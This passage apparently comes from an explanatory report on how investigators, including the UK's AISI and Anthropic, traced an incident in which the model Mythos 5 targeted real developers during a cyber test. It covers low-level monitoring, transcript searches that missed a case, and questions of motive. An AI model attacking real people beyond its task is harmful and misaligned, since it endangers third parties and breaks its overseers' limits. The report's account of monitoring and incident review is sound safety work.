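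The first two findings came from the kind of evidence that a monitor beneath the agent can collect. It might also have established the third if it could read the agent's web traffic before encryption. The fourth came from both what the agents wrote to one another and what they did. The last two findings concern motive, and neither investigation reached them from low-level records alone.

These records are useful only if someone searches them. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed an attack from January 2026 because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no further cases as severe as the four Anthropic already knew about.

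AISI stopped Mythos 5's runs within an hour without needing to know what the model believed. Motive mattered afterwards, when the investigators had to decide what to fix. If the model had simply mistaken a real person for a fictional one, clearer information might have prevented the attack. But it made no difference in the replays, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend investigating whether training favours models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.
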